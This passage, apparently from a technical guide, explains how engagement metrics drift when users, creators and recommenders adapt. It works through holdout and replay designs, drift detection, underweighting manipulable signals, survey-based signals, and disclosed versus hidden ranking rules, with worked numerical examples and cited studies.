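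Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements. After each change, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, and exponential curves with a single learning rate fit all ten cases reasonably well. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the direction of this shift to the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked before. Quality here means both an advertisement's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to.

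Because of these results, Google built a model that predicts the long-run effect of a change from short-term measurements, and cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years. The model was based on few data points, since each required a study of about three months. It also didn't cover changes to the look of the page, whose effects the team found much harder to model.

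The same comparison is harder to interpret when a system personalises what it shows. Suppose version B leads people to watch more documentaries, and the recommender learns to offer them more. After everyone returns to version A, the people who had B still get more documentaries, so they watch more of them even if their tastes and habits haven't changed. A team can reduce this problem by freezing the records that the recommender uses for some participants, but those people then get worse recommendations.

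### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A large experiment shows how much this ambiguity can matter. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a one-week campaign in 2022 on one of China's largest video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users.

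The boost stopped for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one in 400 recommendations. About 18% of the treatment group got a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 2.18% more than the control group, and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for another six weeks before the difference became undetectable. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

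The campaign may have given people a habit of staying up late. Luo and colleagues think it more likely that the recommender had been showing some users too few videos related to celebrities. In their view, the reminders revealed that these users liked such videos, and the recommender then changed what it offered them.

Their best evidence is the pattern of recommendations after the boost ended. Categories that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see, such as games, anime and sports, gained a larger share of the feed. Users also became more likely to watch the videos they were offered, but this increase occurred in almost all categories and didn't follow the same pattern. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, interest should have grown most in the related categories. Use of live streams, which are in a separate part of the app, didn't change, so people don't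 seem to have become more attached to the app as a whole.

The changed feeds are good evidence that the recommender played a part, but not that it started the process, because a recommender also reacts when people form a new habit. If people watch more games and anime late at night, for instance, a habit of staying up would raise the share of those categories without the recommender learning anything about anyone's taste. The share of celebrity videos in recommendations was only 1.5% above its usual level during the campaign and 0.6% above it afterwards, while the share of games videos was about 3.9% higher in both periods.

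Luo and colleagues also report that the share of celebrity videos grew most among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as their explanation predicts. But the differences between user groups were not statistically significant. The retrained recommender is still the more likely explanation for most of the lasting effect, since a single half-minute video seems unlikely to create a habit that lasts two months without reinforcement from the feed.

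Freezing the recommender's records for half of the treated users would have settled the question. Habit would be the better explanation if their late-night use had stayed high, and the recommender would be if it had fallen to the control group's level. Without such a test, a team that looked only at behaviour after the campaign could easily have concluded that people had changed.

Effects don't always last after a treatment ends. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment at Spotify in which large effects on which podcasts people followed shrank quickly after the treatment ended, and some disappeared. The Chinese result may also be too small, because the recommender learns from all users together. What it learnt from the treatment group could have changed the control group's feeds too, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

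### Randomising creators or whole markets

A platform can measure how creators respond by randomising creators instead of viewers. It might pay half of them by the new metric and half by the old one, then compare the videos they make over the next few months. All of a creator's views count under one rule, so creators have the same reason to adapt as they would after a full launch.

This design still has two weaknesses. Creators compete for the same viewers, so one who gains from cliffhangers may be taking views from creators under the old rule, and that gain will disappear once everyone uses cliffhangers. Most viewers also watch videos from both groups, so the experiment can show how the videos changed but not how the change affected viewers' six-month retention.

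Randomising whole markets avoids both problems. The platform introduces the new metric for every viewer and creator in some countries or language areas and keeps the old one in the others. But there are few markets to compare, and adding more users within each market helps little. Goli and colleagues mention the same limitation in older experiments that compared geographic areas.

Suppose a platform assigns ten markets to each version and measures how the link between likes and retention changes. If this change normally varies between markets with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the comparison is

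$$0.10\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10}}\approx0.045$$

The platform would probably notice if the new metric reduced the slope by 0.15, but not if it reduced it by 0.05. Creators who publish in several markets would make the comparison even less clear, because they might make all their videos to suit whichever metric brings in more money.

### Refitting the relationship on fresh outcomes

A metric can still predict the outcome after behaviour changes. For example, people may click less overall but still click most on what keeps them subscribed. To check, a team has to collect new outcome data and refit the relationship between the metric and the outcome.

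Suppose that in the data used to build the index, each extra like in a user's first week went with six-month retention 0.50 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The team deploys the metric, waits until six-month outcomes are available for a new group of users, and now finds a slope of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.04. If the two groups are independent, the difference divided by its standard error is

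$$\frac{0.50-0.35}{\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}}=\frac{0.15}{0.05}=3$$

If the true slope hadn't changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 0.05 to 0.25. For a product change that adds two likes per user, the old slope predicts a gain of 1.0 percentage point in retention, and the new slope predicts 0.7. The comparability assumption, that old and new users with the same signals have the same expected outcome, has probably failed.

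A team that tests many signals needs a stricter threshold. If it tests 20 signals and treats any difference of two standard errors as a change, about one signal will appear to have changed by chance. With a threshold of three standard errors, the chance of any false alarm among the 20 is about 5%.

The slope of a fitted straight line can also fall when the relationship is stable but curved. For example, the first ten likes may strongly predict that a user will stay, while the next ten add little. If users then start to give more likes, more of them fall in the flat part of the curve, and the fitted line becomes flatter. Comparing old and new users who gave the same number of likes, say five or fifteen, can help show whether likes have actually become less predictive.

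Even a correctly fitted slope describes differences between users, which may not match what happens when a team raises the signal. On Pandora, estimates from ordinary usage data suggested that more advertising reduced paid subscriptions, but an experiment showed that it increased them. A team with many long experiments can get a better estimate by plotting each experiment's effect on likes against its effect on retention.

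This plot can also show a false relationship, as Sigerson and colleagues explain. If the treatment group in an experiment happens to contain more enthusiastic users than the control group, both likes and retention will be higher there. Across many experiments with small effects, these chance differences create a strong relationship even when none of the treatments did anything. To remove the false relationship, the team can randomly split each experiment's users into two halves and take the effect on likes from one half and the effect on retention from the other. Random error in the measured effect on likes will still make the slope look flatter than it is.

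Few organisations have enough long experiments to build an index this way. But workshop participants agreed that a team can use even one or a few to check an index built another way. The experiments should resemble the changes the team wants to judge, since an index that works for changes to notifications may be misleading for changes to ranking.

### Finding out why the slope fell

Suppose the team in the example kept a holdout on the old metric, and the slope in the holdout has also fallen, to 0.36. The cause must then affect the holdout too. Creators may have changed their videos, which everyone watches, or something may have changed outside the platform, such as a new rival launching.

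If the holdout's slope is still close to 0.50, the cause lies in the new system or in the people who use it. The team can separate these by replaying the old policy, which means switching a random group of users from the new system back to the old one. The music-player experiment used the same logic when it gave everyone randomly chosen songs. Here are some invented results:

| Group | System for the past six months | System now | Slope |
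|---|---|---|---|
| Users before the launch | Old | Old | 0.50 |
| Holdout | Old | Old | 0.48 |
| Replay group | New | Old | 0.44 |
| Everyone else | New | New | 0.35 |

The holdout and the replay group now get content chosen in the same way, so the gap of 0.04 between them comes from people who have changed. The replay group and everyone else have had the same experience but now get different content, so the gap of 0.09 comes from the changed selection. The remaining 0.02 affects the holdout as well, and comes from creators or from outside. The three parts add up to the total fall of 0.15:

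$$0.15=\underbrace{(0.50-0.48)}_{\text{creators or outside}}+\underbrace{(0.48-0.44)}_{\text{changed people}}+\underbrace{(0.44-0.35)}_{\text{changed selection}}$$

In this case the team should look mainly at what its system shows. If the largest gap had been between the holdout and the replay group, the team would have more reason to study how users had adapted.

The replay has to restore the recommender's old records as well as the old ranking formula. Otherwise the replay group will keep getting recommendations based on how it behaved under the new system, and the team may think people have changed when only the recommender has been retrained. The restored records will be six months out of date, so the holdout should use equally old ones. The team should also analyse everyone it assigned to each group, including those who have left, or differences in who stayed will look like differences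 in behaviour.

Explaining why a slope changed takes much more data than detecting that it changed. If each slope has a standard error of 0.04, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.057, which is larger than the 0.04 attributed to changed people in the table. Each group would need eight times as many users for a difference of 0.04 to equal two standard errors. Measuring the replay group's six-month outcomes also takes another six months, and some people may have gone back to their old habits by then. Comparing two successive refits is faster, but it can't separate the effects of feedback from those of outside changes.

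If the slope falls sharply in the holdout, the cause could be creators adapting to the metric or outside events. To find out which, the team could recalculate the slope separately for likes on videos from before and after the launch. If only likes on newer videos predict the outcome less well, creators are the more likely cause, whereas a new rival should weaken the slope for both old and new videos. Old videos lose their appeal with age, so the team would need to compare them with videos that were equally old in earlier years. If the platform launched the metric in only some markets, comparing those markets with the rest gives a more direct answer.

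### Novelty, season and user mix

The slope sometimes falls for reasons that have little to do with adaptation to the metric. People often try a new feature because it is new, so their use of it in the first few days may poorly predict whether they will stay. One platform in the workshop discards the first few days of data for this reason, although participants disagreed about how often novelty changes a decision. A team can check for novelty by launching to random groups on different dates, then comparing their slopes in the same calendar week. If only the newest group's slope is lower and the earlier groups' slopes are near the original 0.50, novelty is the likely cause.

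The slope between the metric and the outcome may differ between December and June because people have more free time over the holidays. Comparing the same months in different years helps, but a holdout is better because the people in it experience the same season and news as everyone else.

Changes in the mix of users can be just as misleading. Suppose each like goes with 0.20 points of retention among new users and 0.60 points among established ones, and that both groups give the same number of likes on average, with the same spread. When new users make up 25% of the total, the overall slope is

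$$0.25\times0.20+0.75\times0.60=0.50$$

If a marketing campaign raises their share to 62.5%, the overall slope falls to 0.35, as it did in the slope test, even though the slope within each group is unchanged. The team can see that only the mix has changed by fitting the slopes separately or by weighting the new data to match the old mix. But if the new metric drove established users away, reweighting would hide some of the damage, so the team should also check whether the mix in the holdout changed by the same amount.

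Short experiments have a related problem, since very active users are more likely to appear in them. Someone who opens an app once a month will miss most seven-day tests, and may react differently from someone who opens it every hour.

New AI assistant models often launch with advertising and press coverage, which can also increase use. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) proposes comparing people who use the assistant for different tasks, because a new version usually improves some abilities more than others. If it is much better at coding but only slightly better at writing, people who mostly code should increase their use more than people who mostly write, while general publicity should affect both groups. This works only if publicity and season affect both groups equally, which is doubtful when the advertising is about coding.

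### Detecting drift that a model causes

A team without a holdout can't rely on standard drift detectors to identify adaptation, because they raise an alarm when a stream of data changes but don't show whether the deployed model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, CheckerBoard, that deliberately changes the model's predictions to determine whether they caused the change.

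A lender, for example, could approve every applicant above a certain income and reject the rest for some time, then reverse the rule, and keep alternating. If approval encourages similar people to apply, the approved group's share of applicants will grow in each period. A recession might also change who applies, but those changes wouldn't reverse each time the lender switched the rule. The method compares the mix of applicants at the start and end of each period, then tests statistically whether it changed as predicted.

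In simulations with 100,000 cases each, CheckerBoard usually detected strong feedback from the predictions. When there was no feedback, it still raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the setting, even though the test's threshold was 1%. It still worked despite sudden outside changes, unless they happened more often than the switches.

ADWIN, a standard detector, was better at detecting feedback from an ordinary model, but it would have reacted the same way to outside drift. DDM, another standard detector, checks for rising prediction errors. It missed the feedback every time because the feedback didn't make the model less accurate. A team that monitors only its error rate could miss adaptation for the same reason.

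CheckerBoard is far from ready for routine use. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested it only on simulated feedback, some of which they added to real datasets. It failed on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. It also requires a team to knowingly make many predictions that may be wrong, which would be hard to justify for loans and unpleasant for viewers. It must run before retraining reaches a stable point, because the data then stop changing and there is no drift to detect.

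A video platform could try a milder version by giving a small boost to long videos for three months, then to short videos for the next three. If creators' uploads followed the boosts, the ranking would be causing at least part of the change. The platform would still need six-month outcomes to tell whether watch time now predicted retention less well. Creators who take more than three months to change their videos would also always be responding to the previous boost.

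## Choosing a remedy and judging its cost

Once a team has a reasonable idea why its metric has become less predictive, it can choose a remedy. Every remedy has a drawback, usually that it reduces accuracy or takes money or time, and one aimed at the wrong cause can make the metric worse. The easiest to try is giving less weight to signals that people can change with little effort.

### Using a signal less than the data justify

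In the earlier gaming example, creators push up a signal in proportion to its weight. With $k=1$, retraining settles at a weight of 0.68, although 0.59 gives a lower error. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study the same model and explain why retraining stops too high. Let $\hat q$ be the best linear prediction of a video's value $q$ from the signal $s$, given how much creators game at the current weight $w$. The error then splits into two parts:

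$$E[(q-ws)^2]=\underbrace{E[(q-\hat q)^2]}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{E[(ws-\hat q)^2]}_{\text{imperfect use}}$$

The total loss has two parts. Gaming destroys some information however the team uses the signal, and using any weight other than the best-fitting one adds a further loss. At the stable weight of 0.68, the first part is 0.318 and the second is zero. Cutting the weight to 0.59 lowers the first part to 0.258 and raises the second to 0.031, for a total of 0.289. For a small cut from the stable weight, the first part falls roughly in proportion to the cut, while the second rises only with its square, so some cut always reduces the total.

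The cut in weight shouldn't be very large. Frankel and Kartik prove that if the ability to game is unrelated to quality, the best weight is between 79% and 100% of the stable weight, and closer to 79% the easier the signal is to manipulate. When a metric combines several signals, they expect the easily manipulated ones to need the largest cuts. For instance, a credit score should rely more on the length of someone's credit history than on how much of their limit they use, if the history is harder to change.

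The lower weight, 0.59, is hard to keep. Creators game the signal less at that weight, so the signal looks better and the next refit gives a weight of 0.74. On the current data, raising the weight to 0.74 reduces the error from 0.289 to 0.258, but the error rises to 0.370 once creators adjust. Whoever proposes the higher weight will therefore always have good evidence for it, unless the team judges weights only after creators have had time to respond.

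Competition can also make the commitment pointless. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses out to banks that don't, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that a competitive market will probably end up at the stable weight. Similarly, if a small video platform's creators post the same videos everywhere, lowering a weight would make the platform's predictions less accurate and hardly change what the creators make.

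Underweighting a signal is appropriate when people raise it through wasted effort. If creators raise it by making better videos, a lower weight discourages those improvements, and the best weight may be higher than the stable one. To check whether a cut is working, the team can refit the weight after creators have had time to respond. The fitted weight should rise, because the signal should have become more informative. If it doesn't, creators probably aren't responding to the weight, and the team is discarding useful information.

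### Measuring what it costs people to move a signal

How much to cut each signal's weight depends on how easily people can change that signal. Podimata notes that most of the theory assumes the designer already knows this. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured it in a field experiment in Kenya and built the results into a decision rule.

A study recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those that many Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people according to how it classified them.

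In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which gave a baseline. In others the app offered a randomly chosen reward for changing one thing, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. The researchers estimated costs from the size of the response. If $x_i$ is someone's ordinary behaviour, $\beta$ the weights in the rule and $C_i$ that person's costs, their behaviour under the rule is

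$$x_i(\beta)=x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta$$

The robust rule uses the weights that predict best after this response. Apart from a penalty against overfitting, it solves

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\;E\Big[\big(y_i-\beta_0-\beta'(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is the characteristic to predict, such as income. An ordinary regression leaves out the term $C_i^{-1}\beta$.

Outgoing calls were about 17 times as hard to change as outgoing texts. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. The standard rule for spotting high earners deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and the robust rule deducted only 0.11, but both gave calls nearly the same weight.

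In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied which rule the app used and whether participants could see the rule. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) in dollars, pooled over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payout was about $3.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
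|---|---|---|
| No reward, ordinary behaviour | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, rule hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, rule shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The robust version had 13% less error when people could see the rule and only about 1% more on ordinary behaviour. A team that expects people to learn its rule can therefore protect against this with little loss of accuracy.

The comparison for visible rules rests on only 468 person-weeks. The comparison for income alone, where the errors were 3.87 and 3.66, rests on 165. Simple models of phone use explained less than 2% of the variation in income or intelligence, so gaming could not have reduced their accuracy much. The model also predicted an error of 3.85 for the robust rule when visible, but the actual error was 4.31. It treats every change in behaviour as gaming, so it can't be used unaltered where a change in behaviour might improve the outcome.

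Few teams can spend months paying people to change their behaviour, but rougher estimates of the costs may be good enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how people would respond to such payments. The costs implied by their predictions were lower than the measured costs, but the two had a correlation of 0.75.

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, tests costs taken from hypothetical survey questions. These were far from the measured costs, and for outgoing texts they were over 100 times as high. The model still predicts that a rule for income based on the survey costs would achieve about four fifths of the improvement that measured costs would bring. For intelligence, it predicts no improvement. Nobody has tried the survey-based rules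 on real participants.

The appendix also covers the case where a rule is already live. A platform could randomly raise or lower what creators earn per like and record how the number of likes changes. It would then have to infer how creators would behave with no reward, so the estimates depend more on the model being right.

The cost of manipulating a signal also falls as people find new tricks. The Kenyan team tried to allow for this by running focus groups on the best ways to manipulate each behaviour, then telling participants about them. If people start moving a signal further than the estimated costs predict, the costs need to be measured again.

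### Signals that are closer to what people value

A team can also use signals that are harder to influence. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. It describes short surveys about individual items and better measures of quality as the most promising near-term options.

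Surveys can reveal things that clicks don't. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter, found that ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to political opponents, which users said made them feel worse about those opponents. Surveys are also harder to manipulate because the platform picks respondents at random, so fans can't volunteer to be surveyed the way they can coordinate likes.

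Surveys yield too few answers to rate most videos directly. To estimate the share of viewers who liked a video with a standard error of five percentage points, a platform needs about 100 answers. If it surveys one viewer in 1,000 and a tenth of them reply, the video needs a million views to get that many. Platforms therefore train models to predict what viewers would have said. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

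Using a model to predict survey answers can make gaming possible again. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a video matches a viewer's interests. Meta trains it on survey answers, but its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the viewer will do. A creator who learns to attract likes might therefore raise a video's predicted survey score even if viewers' actual answers stay the same. Meta doesn't report this happening.

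In a test with over 10 million users, the new model raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.8%. Meta says retention improved too, but gives no figure. Over a third of the videos the model classed as good matches weren't. The published results don't cover whether creators will adapt to the model.

A sensible precaution is to keep some survey answers out of training and use them only for checking. If predicted satisfaction rises among the top-ranked videos while the satisfaction reported in those answers stays flat, someone has probably found a way to raise the prediction without making viewers more satisfied.

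The people who run a survey can also game it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. A team should therefore fix the wording before it sees which version favours its plans. Wording also affects how much the answers vary. Almost everyone gives a four or a five when asked whether a post was worth their time, which is presumably why one YouTube survey offered answers ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

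Surveys about people's lives in general are closer still to what matters, but ranking changes seldom move them by more than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 6,300 responses in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking, it found no difference in well-being between users who had the ranking and users who had been held out of it for six months. The survey could have missed a small effect, but a team can't use such an insensitive measure to guide its ranking decisions.

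Quality ratings come from paid raters or from classifiers trained on their judgements. Creators can imitate whatever raters look for, or copy other people's posts. In 2019 Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of its most popular pages for American identity groups, and that they mainly reposted content that had already done well. A copied post is as well made as the original, so a rater who sees only the post can't tell that it was copied. Some platforms also score where a post came from and whether it is original.

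Buttons such as "see less like this" are informative when people use them. Adding this kind of negative feedback to Facebook's ranking raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. But on most platforms, only a few per cent of users use such controls. Some of them do so to suppress other people's posts, which has led platforms to cap each user's influence or give users trust scores.

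Another option is to count agreement between people who usually disagree. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of Sparkable, a small non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics. A single group of fans can't produce this pattern, and faking it is much more work than buying likes, because a campaign would first have to run accounts that argue with each other for months. The approach will tend to miss good posts that only one group cares about.

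### Changing what creators gain

The remedies so far make the metric harder to game. A platform can also change which responses it rewards. When one format does best, for example, creators copy it, and showing viewers a more varied selection of existing videos doesn't give creators a reason to make something else.

Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, propose training the recommender to reward difference. In their model a creator with a video $x$ changes it to whatever $x'$ gives the best score after costs:

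$$\max_{x'}\;\text{score}(x')-\alpha\,\|x-x'\|^2$$

The recommender is trained to rank videos accurately and to avoid recommending videos that will be similar to one another once creators have made their expected changes. Suppose two cooks make nearly identical pasta videos, but one has more potential viewers who like quick meals and the other has more who like baking. Scores that slightly exaggerate this difference give the cooks a reason to make different videos, so people who might watch either cook have a real choice.

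In simulations, including one that used Yelp restaurant data, this training increased diversity, whereas ignoring creators' responses could make content more alike. The training reduces accuracy somewhat, but the platform can limit the loss in advance. No real creators took part, and the method assumes that the platform knows how hard it is for creators to change their content.

It also does nothing about quality, since two different kinds of clickbait count as diverse. A platform could ask viewers whether they see too few new topics, as YouTube has done. If measured diversity rises and their answers don't change, creators are probably varying things that viewers don't care about.

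A recommender that matches people very precisely can also discourage creators from making much. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who stick to their speciality and choose only how often to post. The platform controls how strongly it favours the best match over other videos, and exploration means favouring it less.

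Suppose two creators compete for viewing worth $100 and each video costs $1 to make. Every viewer values a video from creator A at 1 and one from creator B at 0.5. If the platform is $r$ times as likely to show a given video by A as one by B, each creator makes $100r/(1+r)^2$ videos in equilibrium.

| How much likelier a video by A is to be shown | Share of viewing that goes to A | Average satisfaction | Videos made |
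|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 0.75 | 50 |
| 4 times | 80% | 0.90 | 32 |
| 9 times | 90% | 0.95 | 18 |

As matching gets more precise, A hardly needs to post to keep the viewers, and B can't win them by posting more. Raising precision from 4 to 9 increases satisfaction by 0.05 but cuts the number of videos from 32 to 18. A short test that randomises viewers would show most of the gain in satisfaction but little of the loss in output, because creators would still get nearly all their traffic under the old rule.

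Yao and colleagues treat the number of videos as the long-term benefit and let the platform decide how much to value it. More videos won't help retention if they are bad. The paper says that creators on Instagram post more when they get more traffic, but it gives no details, citing confidentiality.

Exploration should also weaken gaming, because each extra point of score brings in fewer views. But it reduces the reward for better work by the same amount, so it suits a platform that lacks new material better than one with widespread gaming. If uploads rise but the long-term outcome doesn't improve, exploration is only adding volume.

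### Hiding, randomising or disclosing the rule

Many companies keep their rules secret and update them when people work them out. The Kenyan experiment gives some support for secrecy, since the standard rule's error was 4.00 when hidden and 4.93 when shown. People who couldn't see the rule may also have guessed it wrongly. The rule for high earners rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. Participants who couldn't see it made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, while those who could see it made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. But none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the experiment doesn't establish which way people guess.

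Keeping a rule secret works only until someone discovers it, and then the people who know it have an advantage over those who don't. Björkegren and colleagues therefore recommend a robust rule even to those who intend to hide it. In their setting, a visible robust rule had an error of 4.31, about 8% more than the hidden standard rule. They treat this difference as an upper limit on the accuracy lost through openness, because it would be smaller if the hidden rule leaked.

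In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, easier gaming can raise average quality, which is another reason to publish the rule, although viewers aren't necessarily better off. Secrecy seems most defensible against spam and fraud, where the designer wants no response at all. It is a poor choice when people could use the information to improve the outcome. If people who talk to each other suddenly change their behavior in similar ways, that is a sign that a hidden rule has leaked.

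Randomising the rule can make gaming unprofitable even when everyone knows the rule. Frankel and Kartik mention work by Braverman and Garg that recommends randomisation for yes-or-no decisions. The platform in the earlier example pays $1 for videos scoring at least 60, and tricks cost 5 cents a point. If it instead paid $1 with a probability that rose steadily from zero at a score of 47.5 to certainty at 72.5, each extra point in that range would be worth 4 cents on average, so nobody would use tricks to buy points.

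If scores without tricks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the lottery leads to the wrong decision on about 6% of videos, split evenly between unqualified and qualified ones. With the fixed bar at 60, the platform wrongly paid for 20% of videos. A fixed bar of 80 led to no mistakes, but only because qualified creators spent money on tricks. The lottery's drawback is that two equally good videos can get different results, which creators may find hard to accept. It also fails against anyone who can buy points for less than 4 cents each, and their videos would start to bunch near 72.5.

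An institution can also publish one model and use another. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, extend performative prediction to this case. If $\theta_D$ is the disclosed model and $\theta_M$ the one that makes the decisions, the institution's average loss is

$$E_{z\sim D(\theta_D)}\big[\ell(z;\theta_M)\big]$$

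People respond to the model they see, $\theta_D$, so the institution can choose $\theta_D$ to make them easier to predict and use a separate model, $\theta_M$, to predict them. This can never do worse than using one model for both, and the paper shows it often does better.

In the earlier retention example, predictions pulled two groups away from their natural rates of 60% and 40%, and the best single model had a squared error of 0.225. Suppose instead that the groups are borrowers and the rates are loan repayment rates. A deceptive bank publishes predictions of 100% and 0%, which pushes repayment to 75% and 25%. It privately predicts those resulting rates, so its squared error falls to 0.188. Its predictions are better partly because it has driven more people in the second group to default.

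Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also consider institutions that limit their own deception because they fear losing users or their reputation. They find that these limits don't protect users enough, and argue for regulation. Anyone auditing someone else's metric needs to check that changing a disclosed signal changes the decision as described, because a published description alone isn't enough evidence of what drives decisions.

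### Matching the remedy to the cause

Before choosing a remedy, a team should refit the relationship on fresh outcomes to check whether it has changed. If it has, comparing the holdout, the replay group and everyone else gives a rough idea of the cause. The table gives starting points.

| Main cause | Try first | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system exploits a shortcut | Forbid the shortcut, or add a signal it doesn't move | A lower short-term metric | The system finds another shortcut |
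| Users have learnt | Refit separately by experience and product version | Waiting for outcomes | Slopes keep changing among equally experienced users |
| Users are signalling | Offer a direct control, and stop judging items by signals used for steering | Few people use controls | Likes still jump when the explanation of the feed changes |
| Creators are gaming | Cut the weight according to cost, then change what earns money | Some accuracy, and paid experiments | The fitted weight doesn't rise after the cut |
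| Something outside has changed | Refit at the full fitted weight | The new fit may soon be out of date | The holdout's slope keeps moving |

A remedy for gaming can do harm when the cause is different. Suppose the extra noise in the signal comes from outside and is as large as the noise from gaming at the stable weight of 0.68. Cutting the weight to 0.59 doesn't reduce that noise, so the error rises slightly, from 0.318 to 0.330, and larger cuts raise it more. Treating learning as gaming is likely to be worse. If people rephrase questions more because they have become good at using an assistant, penalising answers that lead to rephrasing would count against the versions of the assistant that suit them best.

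Users who press "like" to steer their feeds need different treatment from creators who game the metric to attract likes, even when the recorded "like" is the same. The team can keep using likes meant for steering to personalise feeds, but should leave them out of the surrogate index until it has refitted the index on outcomes from users who steer.

If two causes are about equally important, it makes sense to start with the remedy that is easiest to reverse. A team can undo a refit in a day, but creators who have rebuilt their channels around a new payment rule won't quickly go back. Changing one thing at a time also shows which remedy worked, although with a six-month outcome each one takes at least six months to judge.

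Sometimes the right decision is to stop using a metric, even one that is right more often than wrong. Suppose a team launched 20 changes based on an index, and long holdouts later show that 12 of them raised six-month retention by 0.3 percentage points each while 8 lowered it by 0.5 each. The index was right 60% of the time, but together the changes lowered retention by 0.4 points, so the team would have done better to launch none. Most teams will have only a handful of long holdouts to judge from.

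A team should also stop if creators adapt much faster than outcomes arrive and it has no estimate of the creators' costs, because every refit will be based on behaviour that has already changed. It should also stop if pushing the metric up lowers the outcome and a reasonable change to the rule hasn't fixed this, or if nobody will ever measure the outcome. Important decisions can then wait for a longer test of the outcome itself. For small decisions, survey answers that have never been used in training are probably a better guide than a metric known to be misleading.

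The old metric can still be useful for monitoring, for example as a warning that something has broken, but only if the team removes it from ranking, creators' pay and staff targets, and creators believe it has been removed. Habits will take time to fade, so the team should refit the relationship between the metric and the long-term outcome before drawing strong conclusions from the metric.

A retired metric will probably start to look good again. In the gaming example, creators don't game a signal that has no weight, so it predicts quality perfectly and the next refit gives it a weight of 1. If the team deploys that weight, creators will start gaming the signal again. When the team retires a metric, it should decide what would justify bringing it back. Evidence that the signal has become much harder to manipulate might be enough, but a better fit on data from when nobody had a reason to game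 it shouldn't be.
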